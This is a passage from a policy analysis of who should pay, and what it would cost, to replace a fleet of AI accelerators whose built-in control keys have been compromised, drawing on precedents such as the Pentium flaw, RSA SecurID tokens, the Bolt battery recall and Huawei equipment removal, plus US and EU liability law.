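Owners replace their chips eventually without any order. If the owners of the reference fleet would have spent the $18.5 billion in two years anyway, a forced replacement brings the purchase forward. At 10% interest, a payment of $18.5 billion in two years is worth $15.3 billion today:

18.5 − 18.5 / 1.1² = 3.2

Buying early therefore costs at least $3.2 billion. This is a lower bound for several reasons, the largest being that the same money buys more computing power later. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose about 45% a year from 2023 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation. If that continued, the owners could match the fleet in two years for $8.8 billion, or $7.3 billion in present value, and buying early would cost them $11.2 billion.

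Progress has been uneven, however. Performance per dollar improved by only about 6% a year between 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell replaced earlier chips. In a slow period like the first, buying early would cost $4.9 billion. An owner ordered to buy just before a new generation arrives would lose the most.

An owner who replaces chips every five years and has to replace them two years early will also make each later purchase two years early. At constant prices, this raises the cost from $3.2 billion to $8.5 billion. If performance per dollar kept improving by 45% a year, the later purchases would be cheaper and add less to the total, which would be $12.4 billion. These figures exclude the work lost during the swap and the value of the old chips, which the owner could otherwise have sold or moved to less demanding jobs.

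The same calculation shows that $18.5 billion overstates many owners' losses. An owner who had planned to upgrade in two years would get new chips now and skip that upgrade, so the real loss is perhaps $3 billion to $12 billion. The loss is smaller if the upgrade was due sooner, and it approaches the full $18.5 billion only for owners who would never have replaced the chips.

Waiting avoids this loss but leaves the whole fleet exposed for two years, or 365 million chip-days. If production were instant, replacing the fleet immediately would cost about $9 to $34 for each chip-day of exposure avoided. Switching the chips off costs $72 per chip-day. So early replacement is usually the cheaper way to reduce exposure, and a shutdown makes sense mainly for chips that are too dangerous to leave on until their replacements arrive.

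Growth in computing power elsewhere slightly strengthens the case for waiting. If the world's stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, a fleet that began as 5% of it would be 0.8% two years later. But the chips would be as powerful as before, so they could still do any dangerous work they could do at the start.

### Replacing the largest clusters first

Replacement could also cover only part of the fleet, or happen in stages. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025. Suppose that each of these five companies holds one cluster of 50,000 chips, together making up half of the reference fleet, and that smaller owners hold the other half.

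| Stage | Chips replaced | Cost of new chips | Old chips left | Largest old cluster left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 clusters of 50,000 | 250,000 | $9.25 billion | 250,000 | 6,000 chips |
| 25 clusters of 6,000 | 150,000 | $5.55 billion | 100,000 | 500 chips |
| 200 clusters of 500 | 100,000 | $3.7 billion | 0 | none |

Spending half the money removes half the chips, whatever the order of replacement, but it shrinks the largest cluster by much more than half. Fifty thousand B200s have the computing power of about 127,000 H100s. That is more than any single data centre had before February 2025, according to Epoch AI's record of the largest sites, and enough for the kind of training run described at the start. A cluster of 6,000 B200s has the computing power of about 15,000 H100s.

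With a quarter of Nvidia's output, the authority could finish replacing the chips in the large clusters by about day 124 if it started with them. If it instead sent new chips to every site at the same pace, each large cluster would still have 25,000 old chips then, and the last of these would remain until about day 177. The authority could also stop after the first stage and leave the rest to normal upgrades. Based on the figures above, this would save $1.6 billion to $6.2 billion in early buying but leave 250,000 compromised chips in use.

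Whether this is the right order depends on what the authority fears. Large training runs need many chips working closely together, so breaking up the big clusters matters a great deal, as long as nobody recombines the small ones. Running copies of a finished model doesn't need a big cluster, so 250,000 scattered chips would still provide a lot of computing power for that.

The largest clusters are also the easiest to find and inspect. An authority worried mainly about losing track of chips might do better starting with the small owners and putting monitors in the large data centres until their chips are replaced. In the example, the 200 smallest clusters cost $3.7 billion to replace, two fifths of the cost of the five largest. Replacing them would take far more visits, and some owners might not cooperate.

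## Who paid when faulty or banned equipment had to be replaced before?

Nobody has replaced a fleet of AI chips over a failed key, but companies and governments have replaced processors, login devices, car batteries and parts of telephone networks, at costs of up to several billion dollars. Suppliers generally paid when their products were faulty. The United States reimbursed small network operators for removing banned equipment that still worked, while the United Kingdom left its operators to pay.

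### Faulty products that suppliers replaced

In 1994 users found that Intel's new Pentium processor occasionally got divisions wrong. Intel called the flaw extremely minor and at first restricted who could get a replacement. In December, after weeks of criticism, it offered a new chip to anyone who asked.

Intel's *1994* annual report puts the cost of its flawed Pentium chips at $475 million before tax. According to The Moscow Times' *Minor Chip Flaw Major Cost for Intel*, this included expected replacements and unsold flawed chips. It did not include the income Intel gave up by handing out chips it could have sold. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip* reported that a Pentium cost about $30 to make and sold for $500 to $1,000, and that analysts thought the lost sales could run to billions of dollars. The real loss may have been much smaller, because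 Intel quickly moved production to a corrected version and its Pentium shipments doubled from one quarter to the next.

Replacing a chip for free would cost Nvidia a larger share of the chip's price than it cost Intel, because a B200 sells for four to six times its production cost, compared with at least 17 times for a Pentium.

Intel also wanted the old chips back. Its *Pentium® Processor Replacement Program* required a credit card number from customers who planned to install the new chip themselves, but Intel charged nothing if the old chip arrived within 30 days. Owners could ignore the offer, and Intel had little reason to pursue them because a flawed Pentium mattered mainly to its user. The $475 million is therefore a poor guide to the cost of replacing an entire fleet.

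Intel paid again in 2011, for a fault in a chipset, the companion chip that connects a PC's processor to its disks and other devices. A computer maker's tests had found high error rates soon after the launch, before any consumer complained. Intel estimated that repairs and replacements would cost $700 million, but only a little over 100,000 faulty parts had reached customers, according to The Register (2011). That is $7,000 a part, more than most PCs cost, so the two figures must measure different things. Intel had agreed to pay for remaking circuit boards, and much of the $700 million was probably for boards and parts that computer makers had not yet sold. The chipset was cheap, but replacing it was expensive because it was attached to other hardware, and a failed root value in a B200 presents the same difficulty.

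Intel could bear the charge, which it expected to lower its gross margin by four percentage points in the last quarter of 2010 and by two in the next. Four percent of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue would be $4.6 billion, about what Nvidia would spend to make replacements for the reference fleet if it had spare factory capacity.

### RSA and the stolen secrets

The closest precedent for a stolen key involves a much cheaper device, the SecurID token, which displays a constantly changing login code. RSA, a security company owned by EMC, sold the tokens. Each token calculates its codes from a secret stored inside it, so anyone else with the secret can calculate them too.

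Intruders stole information about SecurID from RSA in March 2011. On 2 June, RSA confirmed that attackers had used the information against Lockheed Martin, a US defence contractor, as ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) reported. RSA did not offer to replace tokens until then, about three months after the theft.

RSA's letter offered new tokens only to customers concerned with protecting intellectual property and corporate networks, though its chairman told the Wall Street Journal that the company was ready to replace tokens for nearly every customer. Sophos, another security company, noted that some customers would get extra monitoring of logins instead. RSA was in effect replacing the tokens most worth attacking and monitoring the others, which an authority could also do with AI chips.

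About 40 million tokens were in use, and eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* gives an estimated replacement cost of $1.30 each. Replacing all of them would have cost $52 million, the price of about 1,400 B200s. RSA's bill had reached $66 million by July, including the monitoring, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID*. Neither figure seems to include the staff time customers needed to hand out new tokens, which was probably substantial.

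RSA had a commercial reason to pay. One firm that installed login systems told eWeek that four customers had called in one morning to ask for alternatives. Nvidia's customers would find it harder to leave, because their software and servers are built around its chips. The thieves had shown that the information they stole from RSA was useful, but outsiders still did not know exactly what they had taken when RSA made its offer. An authority might have the same trouble finding out how badly a root key had failed.

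### The Chevrolet Bolt and its battery supplier

The recall of the Chevrolet Bolt, a General Motors (GM) electric car, is closer to an AI chip in cost per item. Two manufacturing defects in the car's batteries could, in rare cases, start a fire. GM first recalled 69,000 older cars and blamed one South Korean factory run by its supplier, LG. It then found that batteries from other LG factories could have the same defects, and in August 2021 it doubled the recall by adding about 73,000 newer cars, as Fortune's *GM will spend $1 billion to recall all Chevy Bolts* (2021) reported. A flaw in a chip's shared design would also affect more than one batch.

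GM promised new battery modules for all the cars. While owners waited, it told them to limit charging to 90% and park outdoors so they could keep driving.

The recall cost $2.0 billion, or about $14,000 a car. LG Electronics agreed to reimburse GM less than eight weeks after GM expanded the recall, and General Motors (2021) expected to recover $1.9 billion of the cost. Two LG companies shared that expense. Transport Topics' *GM Gets LG to Cover $1.9 Billion in Bolt EV Recall Costs* puts the group's new provisions at 1.1 trillion won ($918 million), of which LG Energy Solution, the battery maker, took 620 billion won. The new provisions were less than half of what GM expected to recover, so LG had presumably set aside money earlier too.

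GM could trace the defect to a supplier that could afford to pay and wanted to stay on good terms because the two were building battery plants together. Nvidia might be in GM's position if the failure were in a companion part it bought from another company. If thieves stole the root key from Nvidia's own vault, the company would probably have no supplier to bill.

### The US programme for small carriers

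The largest government-funded replacement covered here is the removal of Chinese network equipment from small American carriers. Congress created the "rip and replace" programme in the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. It reimburses carriers for removing, replacing and destroying Huawei and ZTE equipment that the government considers a security risk.

Congress provided $1.9 billion in late 2020, before it knew what the work would cost. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later approved cost estimates totaling $4.98 billion, leaving a gap of $3.08 billion, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Carriers with two million or fewer customers had priority, and the FCC initially allocated them about 39.5% of their approved costs. The FCC turned down Level 3 Communications, which did not have priority,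 because the money had run out.

A carrier with only two fifths of the money it needs faces a difficult choice, because old and new parts of a network have to work together. Partial funding would be more useful for AI chips, which an authority can replace one cluster at a time. For the reference fleet, 39.5% of the money would buy 197,500 new chips, enough to replace every chip in almost four of the five largest clusters in the example above.

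Congress addressed the gap after four years, in December 2024, by allowing the FCC to borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC borrowed the full amount in March 2025. The loan raised the small carriers' allocations to 100% of their original approved estimates and left Level 3 with about 30%. The FCC repaid it in September 2026, after an auction of radio spectrum drew $3.57 billion in winning bids (FCC, 2026).

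Most of the small carriers had until 8 May 2026 to finish. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reported that carriers had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete by mid-June, up from 13 in December. The FCC gave most of the others more time. By the end of May, about five and a half years after the original appropriation, it had approved $1.49 billion in claims, 30% of the estimated cost.

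The shortage of money explains only part of the delay. Eight months after the FCC made full funding available, carriers had certified only 13 projects as complete, although some of the others may have been nearly done. In the latest status updates, 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share in the previous FCC report. About 15% were short of workers, another 15% blamed the weather, and 11% had trouble with permits or access to sites. AI chips sit in far fewer buildings than telecom equipment does, so weather and permits should matter less, but the supply problem would probably be worse.

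The FCC has been better at controlling payments than at finishing the work. By its own count, less than 0.1% of payments have been improper. Reviewers check claims against invoices and a catalogue of expected prices. They also compare the capabilities of the new equipment with those of the old, which helps stop carriers from upgrading at public expense. A chip replacement program would need a similar comparison.

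Making sure that carriers destroy the old equipment has been harder. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that one provider paid $11,000 to settle after admitting it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed the equipment it removed. The FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for another company that had kept inspectors out of two sites. Both sums are less than half the price of one B200, so an owner who secretly kept a few chips could easily gain more than it lost in penalties. The FCC can also reclaim all the money it has paid a carrier that breaks the rules. A similar power would deter chip owners much more strongly, at least those who had accepted the money.

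This evidence comes mainly from small carriers, because the programme was designed for them. It cannot show how Microsoft or Amazon would respond, or whether Congress would be willing to reimburse them.

### The UK order to network operators

In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks. US sanctions had cut Huawei off from American chip technology, and the National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer manage the risk from the company's products. Operators had to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment by the end of that year and have until the end of 2027 to remove what they already own.

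The minister told Parliament that this and earlier restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years (Hansard, *UK Telecommunications*, 2020). He attributed up to £1 billion of that to restrictions from January, up to £500 million to the ban on new purchases, and hundreds of millions more to removal. These were costs to industry, according to *Telecommunications* (Warman, 2020), a written answer by another minister. Warman declined to publish the modelling, which used commercially sensitive information, so nobody outside government can check the calculation.

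DCMS's official impact assessment, *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020* (2020), estimates that restricting high-risk suppliers would cost £1.58 billion over ten years and that excluding them from 5G and full-fibre networks would cost £2.10 billion. Operators would bear nearly all of this. The government and the regulator would spend only £7 million to £12 million on monitoring, or about half a percent of the cost of exclusion. Neither total includes losses from delays in building the new networks.

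Huawei had built about two thirds of BT's 4G radio network but only about a third of Vodafone's, the companies told a House of Commons committee. Data Center Dynamics' *BT misses Huawei equipment decommission deadline* reports that BT put its cost at around £500 million between 2020 and 2025, a quarter of the government's upper estimate for the whole industry. The bill would have been much larger if the order had also covered older networks. BT and Vodafone warned in 2020 that removing Huawei from their 3G, 4G and 5G networks would cost each of them billions, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government enshrines law to strip out high risk suppliers tech*.

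The decision became legally binding only in October 2022, when the government sent formal directions to 35 operators. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) lists fines of up to 10% of turnover, or £100,000 a day for a continuing breach. The government relaxed two interim deadlines because the pandemic and supply problems could have led to network outages. Operators had until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from the network core, which handles functions such as user authentication and call routing, but BT missed that deadline.

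BT has since caught up, and by March 2026 it had removed Huawei completely from its 5G radio network and largely from 4G, according to The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). There is no public figure for the industry as a whole. Ofcom, the regulator, sends the government progress reports, but when asked for a list of breaches, it replied that it did not hold one (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

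The UK kept costs down partly by allowing more than seven years to replace the equipment. The minister said in 2020 that going faster would add considerable cost and delay. A long deadline lets operators use some of the old equipment until it wears out and replace the rest during upgrades they would have made anyway. An equally long deadline for AI chips would also cost little, but it would be almost useless because most of the chips would be out of service before it arrived.

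### The EU's disputed estimates

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed making removal compulsory across the EU, in a revision of the Cybersecurity Act often called CSA2. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal* describes rules for 18 critical sectors, from energy to food. The strictest are for telecom operators, which would have at most 36 months to phase out important equipment containing parts from high-risk suppliers. The most serious breaches could bring penalties of 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

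Three published estimates of the cost differ widely. The Commission expects mobile operators to spend €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years, according to Strand Consult, a telecoms consultancy. GSMA Intelligence's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026), a study that seven operator groups paid for, puts the cost at €30 billion to €40 billion. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU commissioned the highest estimate, €367.8 billion over five years, from the accountants KPMG, as reported by Gao (2026) in *EU Plan to Replace Chinese Technology May Cost USD433 Billion, Report Says*.

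Most of the difference is in what they include.

| Source of estimate | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Mobile networks | €10.2–12.9 billion |
| GSMA Intelligence | Mobile networks | €16–22 billion |
| GSMA Intelligence | Mobile, fixed and transport networks | €30–40 billion |
| KPMG | Telecom losses | €57.4 billion |
| KPMG | Direct losses in all 18 sectors | €146.2 billion |
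| KPMG | Direct and wider losses in all 18 sectors | €367.8 billion |

The highest total is about 30 times the Commission's, but for mobile networks alone the operators' central estimate of €19 billion is only about 1.6 times the Commission's. GSMA Intelligence surveyed operators with nearly half the EU's mobile connections and applied their average cost to the rest. For its lower estimate, it assumed that an operator outside the survey would pay nothing if there was no sign that it had launched a network with high-risk equipment in the past ten years. For its upper estimate, it assumed that these operators would face the same average cost as those surveyed. Strand Consult sides with the Commission, whose figures it considers broadly consistent with experience in countries that have already replaced such equipment.

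KPMG counts both new hardware and write-downs of the old as direct losses. Adding the two in full would count part of the loss twice, because an owner who buys early also gets equipment that will last longer than the old equipment would have. An estimate for AI chips would have the same problem if it added the price of a new B200 to the book value of the chip being replaced.

GSMA Intelligence leaves out write-offs and disruption but separately estimates how losing a large supplier would affect prices. It expects mobile equipment to cost 24% more, and operators' planned investment from 2027 to 2030 to cost about €8.5 billion more. These estimates are based on the assumption that the remaining suppliers would use their stronger position to charge more. The operators who sponsored the study have an interest in a high figure, but a price increase is plausible.

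The proposal is not yet law, so no operator has paid anything under it. In October 2026, the heads of 17 European operators warned that removal could use up money needed for 5G and 6G, according to the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (*Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout*, 2026). By early December, member states had reportedly dropped the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, 2026). Huawei could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). The EU figures are therefore forecasts made during a political dispute.

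### How AI chips differ

The two Intel replacements, RSA's tokens, the Bolt recall and the American and British network removals together cost about $11 billion, using approved or official estimates where the work is unfinished. The new chips alone for the reference fleet would cost $18.5 billion.

| What was replaced | Price or cost per item | Who held the items | Problem for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
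| Pentium processors | $500–1,000 | PC users | Occasional wrong answers |
| SecurID tokens | About $1.30 | Companies and their staff | Risk of break-ins |
| Bolt batteries | About $14,000 | Owners of 142,000 cars | Risk of fire |
| US network equipment | Varies widely | Mostly small carriers | None in normal use |
| UK network equipment | Varies widely | 35 operators | None in normal use |
| B200 accelerators | About $37,000 | Large cloud companies and many smaller owners | None in normal use |

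The B200's high price makes collection more worthwhile but also harder. Nobody would have sent an inspector to recover a $1.30 token, while an authority could spend $1,000 on tracking each B200 and add less than 3% to the bill. But a B200 is also worth hiding or selling, and it is far easier to move than a base station, which has to stay near its customers.

The British case is the closest match on ownership. A regulator could deal with 35 known operators individually and threaten them with large fines because they did business in the country. Much of a compromised fleet might be just as easy to find, because a few large companies would own it. The rest could be spread among smaller owners in several countries, and a fine based on British or American turnover might not deter them.

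In most of the earlier cases, replacements were easier to get than replacement AI accelerators would be. Intel switched its factories to a corrected Pentium within weeks, and British operators could buy from Ericsson and Nokia. American and British network operators still ran into supply delays, even though they had years to do the work and more than one company to buy from. AI companies would gain less from changing supplier, because rival chips need the same scarce parts.

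Whether owners want the replacement may matter more than any of these factors. Bolt owners had good reason to bring in a car that might catch fire, and RSA's customers feared they would be attacked next. Network operators removed working equipment because governments paid or ordered them to. An AI company would also be giving up chips that still worked, and some owners might prefer the compromised ones because they could now use them without the built-in restrictions, a problem that no earlier replacement faced.

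## Who should pay: chipmakers, governments or owners?

Whoever pays the owners first need not bear the cost in the end. A government could compensate owners within weeks and then spend years recovering the money from a chipmaker. The harder question is where the loss should finally fall, and there are four common tests for deciding:

- Fault: whoever caused the failure through carelessness or wrongdoing pays.
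- Cheapest prevention: whoever could have avoided the failure at the lowest cost pays, careless or not.
- Benefit: those who gained from the arrangement pay in proportion to their gain.
- Ability to pay: whoever can absorb the loss without going bankrupt pays.

The party at fault is often also the one that could have prevented the loss most cheaply, but charging for fault and charging for cheapest prevention create different incentives. A chipmaker that pays only when a court finds it careless will meet the court's standard and do no more. If it pays for every lost key, it also has a reason to take precautions a court might never examine, such as putting fewer chips under each key.

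### The case for and against each payer

Chipmakers have the most control over the risk. They keep the root secret, decide how many chips share a key and decide whether to build in a spare. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of an $18.5 billion bill, a better vault that halved the chance would save $92.5 million on average. A chipmaker that had to pay the whole bill would spend up to that amount on the vault. One that had to pay 30% would spend up to about $28 million, and one that paid nothing would have only its reputation as a reason to buy it.

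A chipmaker could reply that it never asked for the mechanism. Without the government's rules, few customers would want working chips replaced, and the leak would cost far less. That is a good argument if a government designed a licence-checking circuit and ordered chipmakers to install it. It is weaker for the root key, which chipmakers already use to check their own firmware and would have to guard anyway. Liability might still make chipmakers resist such mechanisms, though the expected loss in the example is only $370 a chip, or 1% of the price of a B200.

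One argument for making governments pay is that they would impose the rules and the public would benefit. People who have never bought a chip would also be protected from dangerous uses of AI, and taxes are the only practical way to charge them. Having to pay would also make a government weigh the cost of replacing the chips against monitoring them or tolerating the risk before it ordered a replacement. But if taxpayers always pay, a chipmaker has less reason to guard its keys and could even profit from selling the replacements.

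Owners also benefit, particularly any who could buy the chips only because of the built-in controls, and they would receive newer hardware. On the earlier figures, owners who had planned to upgrade in two years would lose $3 billion to $12 billion from early replacement, so giving them $18.5 billion of free chips would leave them $6 billion to $15 billion better off. It is reasonable to ask them to contribute part of that gain.

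Asking owners to pay the whole replacement cost is much harder to defend than asking them to pay part of it, because they cannot inspect the chipmaker's vault and charging them would not make it safer. It would also give them a reason to hide chips, and some could not pay. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* describes many AI cloud companies and model makers as growing faster than their finances can support. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of its cloud partners' data-centre leases, so if a replacement order bankrupted some of them, Nvidia could end up paying part of the cost.

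### Four kinds of failure

A chipmaker that loses its key should bear most of the loss, since it was best placed to prevent it. Responsibility is harder to assign when the company met every agreed security standard and still lost its key to a foreign intelligence agency. Nobody was careless, but the company had chosen how many chips depended on that key. A compromise would cap liability only for chipmakers that met the standard. Under a $5 billion cap, halving a 1% risk of losing the key would still cut a company's expected liability by $25 million.

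If a government agency lets its licensing key leak, the chips need replacing only if they store the agency's public key permanently. Who should pay therefore depends as much on who chose that design as on who lost the key. A government that required the design and then lost the key should pay the full replacement cost. If the chipmaker chose the design against advice, it should share the cost.

Making the treasury pay may not make the agency much more careful, because the officials who run the vault lose nothing themselves. Outside inspections, or giving custody to another body, would probably do more.

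**Several key holders failed together.** Suppose nine holders share licence signing and Petrie's two-thirds rule applies, so a thief needs six keys. If each holder independently had a 5% chance of losing its key over the chips' life, the chance of six or more losses would be about one in a million. Six losses would therefore almost certainly have a common cause, such as a flaw in vault equipment that all the holders used. Whoever supplied or chose that equipment should be the first to pay.

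If nobody can find the cause, an equal split would cost each of the six holders about $3.1 billion, which a small agency could not afford. It would also give holders little reason to be careful, because each would owe nothing unless the other five also failed. A smaller, immediate penalty for each lost key would work better and would alert everyone while the remaining keys were still safe.

An owner that causes the compromise should lose any right to compensation and pay for as much of the damage as it can. Taking a chip apart would not reveal the root secret, but an owner might find a flaw in the start-up code and use it to defeat the controls on every chip of that design.

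An owner at fault may be able to cover little of the replacement bill. One with 500 B200s has $18.5 million of chips, a thousandth of the total. The other owners did nothing wrong, so most of the cost would pass to the chipmaker whose flaw made the attack possible, or to a government that had insisted on the flawed design. An owner who finds a flaw and reports it privately should pay nothing, because otherwise the next owner to find one will keep quiet.

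### American law on claims against chipmakers

An owner would probably recover little from a chipmaker under existing American law unless the purchase contract covered lost keys. Contracts for large orders are usually private, but Nvidia publishes the warranty for its DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer. The warranty covers manufacturing defects and component failures, and only for the original owner. A stolen key is neither of these, and a mistake in the circuit design might not qualify, because the factory made the chip as designed.

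Time limits are another obstacle. Cozen O'Connor, a law firm, notes that buyers generally have four years from delivery to sue over a warranty, and that sellers can disclaim warranties or limit remedies. The right to sue over a chip delivered in January 2025 could therefore expire in January 2029, even if nobody had yet discovered the failure.

Suing for negligence would probably not avoid these limits. In *East River S.S. Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval*, a 1986 shipping case, the Supreme Court unanimously held that a commercial buyer has no product-liability claim when a product damages only itself, and that such a claim belongs under the warranty. American courts generally apply a similar rule outside shipping cases, known as the economic loss rule. A compromised chip has injured nobody and damaged none of its owner's other property, so the rule would probably block the claim.

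After researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown security flaws in processors in 2018, customers sued Intel over chips going back to 2006. Some claims survived three attempts to dismiss them, according to Inside Privacy, but the trial court dismissed those too in 2022. An appeals court upheld that decision the next year, according to Intel's lawyers, Williams & Connolly (2023).

A later suit also failed, partly because the buyers had not shown that the flaw was central to the processor's function (according to the summary in Midpage's *Smith v. Intel Corporation*). Owners of compromised AI chips would face the same difficulty, because they bought computing power and the chips still provide it, even if a government considers the controls central.

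Under California's consumer law, manufacturers need not disclose defects that appear after the warranty expires unless the defects pose an unreasonable safety risk, according to Faegre Drinker's *Ninth Circuit Adheres to Precedent* (2022). An owner could argue that losing control of powerful AI chips is such a risk, but the danger is mostly to other people, and a company that buys thousands of chips may not count as a consumer.

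Large buyers could avoid much of this uncertainty by negotiating a clause that specifies what happens if the root key fails. Small buyers have less bargaining power and would need a statute.

### Compensation when a government takes the chips

Owners would have a better claim against a government that ordered them to hand over their chips. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a federal programme that had required raisin growers to give up 47% of their crop one year and 30% the next without payment. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the market value of the missing raisins, about $480,000, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The Court ruled for the family and held that the government must pay for goods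 it takes, just as it must for land.

Compensation is usually based on market value at the time of the taking. For the reference fleet, that means the price of used B200s, so compensation could be well below $18.5 billion. It would also exclude income lost while the chips were off. Owners could not count on being compensated for a price rise caused by the scheme itself, because the Court noted that it had previously excluded increases that came from speculation about what the government would pay.

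The Court distinguished taking property from regulating its use. An order to surrender chips would probably require compensation, while a ban on using them for large training runs might not, even if it made them much less valuable. A government might therefore choose a ban to save money, but owners willing to break it would still have working chips.

The closest cases on banned goods concern bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire rapidly. In 2018 the US Justice Department classified them as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them. A federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021, FindLaw). The court reasoned that Congress had banned most machine guns before anyone made these devices, so if the classification was valid, their owners had never had a right to keep them.

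In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that bump stocks were not machine guns, which revived the claims. Smith (2026), in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, allowed a manufacturer to seek compensation for more than 85,000 devices that it valued at $350 to $1,200 each. He rejected the government's argument that ordering owners to destroy their property is not a taking if the government never seizes it. This matters for AI chips because an authority would want owners to shred them. But the ruling only lets the case continue, and Prost (2026), in *Modern Sportsman, LLC v. US*, confirmed in August that there was no final judgment.

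The timing of any chip law could be worth billions of dollars. If Congress banned possession of chips with failed keys before the chips went on sale, owners might have no claim to compensation, because they would have bought the chips on those terms. Owners would have a much stronger claim if the ban passed after the keys leaked, but it still wouldn't be certain, because the appeals court in *McCutchen* left open whether the government must compensate owners for a new ban that protects public safety.

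A government could also make surrender of compromised chips a condition of an export licence. In *Horne*, the Court distinguished raisins from pesticides, whose makers had to disclose safety data in return for permission to sell them. Advanced AI chips seem closer to pesticides than to raisins, but disclosing data is a much smaller demand than giving up the product.

Smith notes that when Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it let people keep the ones they already had, partly to avoid a large compensation bill. A government might tolerate a compromised fleet for the same reason.

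None of these rules depends on who lost the key. The government could owe owners compensation even if the chipmaker was entirely to blame, and would then need a contract or statute to recover the money from the chipmaker.

### The EU's recall rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts the duty to act on the manufacturer. A manufacturer that learns its product does not meet the Act's security requirements must immediately correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, as appropriate. National authorities can order the same measures. A recall is a real possibility after a root key fails, at least if attackers could use the key to install forged firmware. The case is less clear if only a usage licence has failed and the chip still protects its owner from attackers.

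The Act as adopted applies in full only from 11 December 2027 and mostly exempts products sold before then, unless someone substantially modifies them later. It would therefore not cover most of a fleet like the B200s. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting does cover older products. That duty began in September 2026 and requires a first warning within 24 hours.

Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the financial year that ended in January, so its maximum fine would be about $5.4 billion. That is more than it would cost Nvidia to make replacements for the reference fleet using spare factory capacity, but much less than the $18.5 billion they would sell for. The Act does not entitle business customers to a free replacement, so who pays would still depend on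 contracts and national law.

### Could Nvidia afford it?

Nvidia made a profit of $120.1 billion in that financial year, according to AP's *Nvidia* (2026), and about $226 billion over the four quarters to October 2026. The table compares both figures with the cost of replacing the reference fleet and the cost of replacing every Blackwell sold by late October 2025 (the $100 billion case). Production cost in the table is 25.2% of revenue, the share implied by Nvidia's gross margin.

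| Replacement | Cost | Share of profit, year to January 2026 | Share of profit, year to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fleet, production cost | $4.7 billion | 4% | 2% |
| Reference fleet, customer price | $18.5 billion | 15% | 8% |
| All Blackwells, production cost | $25.1 billion | 21% | 11% |
| All Blackwells, customer price | $99.5 billion | 83% | 44% |

The profit for the year to October includes gains on Nvidia's investments in other companies, including $23.7 billion before tax in the six months to July. Operating income, which excludes those gains, was about $239 billion before tax, so leaving them out would not change the comparison much. If Nvidia could deduct the cost from its taxable profit, its tax bill would fall by about a sixth of the cost, and taxpayers would in effect bear that share.

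Nvidia could afford to replace the reference fleet. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter, $9.6 billion more than the fleet's full customer price. But it had not set money aside for anything like this. Its reserve for warranty claims due within a year was $2.95 billion in early 2026, according to opencapital.sh's *Current Liabilities*, and that money is presumably for ordinary breakdowns.

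The $100 billion case would be much harder. Nvidia had $56.6 billion in cash and securities at the end of July, and its supply commitments then grew from $279 billion to $390 billion by late October (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Nvidia would probably have to borrow or spread the payments over several years. Replacing every Blackwell sold by July 2026 would cost $250 billion to $300 billion at customer prices, which is more than a year's profit, but producing the replacements would cost about a third of that profit or less.

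These results also come from an exceptionally good year. A serious compromise could itself reduce sales, just when the company needed the money. Smaller chipmakers might not survive the bill for replacing even a modest fleet, and a company that expects such a bill to bankrupt it has little reason to spend more on security to avoid a larger one.

### Ways to split the bill

The table shows five ways to divide the $18.5 billion cost of replacing the reference fleet when the factories are full and every replacement chip could have gone to another customer. The last row assumes that the chipmaker lost the key and that a used B200 is worth 60% of the price of a new one, a figure chosen only for illustration.

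| Arrangement | Chipmaker gives up | Government pays | Owners pay | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker replaces chips free | $18.5 billion | $0 | $0 | Guarding keys, but also hiding leaks |
| Government buys chips at full price | $0 | $18.5 billion | $0 | Caution before ordering replacement |
| Owners buy their own | $0 | $0 | $18.5 billion | Delay and concealment by owners |
| Government buys chips at production cost | $13.8 billion | $4.7 billion | $0 | Guarding keys and quick surrender |
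| Chipmaker pays for used chips, owners pay the rest | $11.1 billion | $0 | $7.4 billion | Guarding keys without giving owners a free upgrade |

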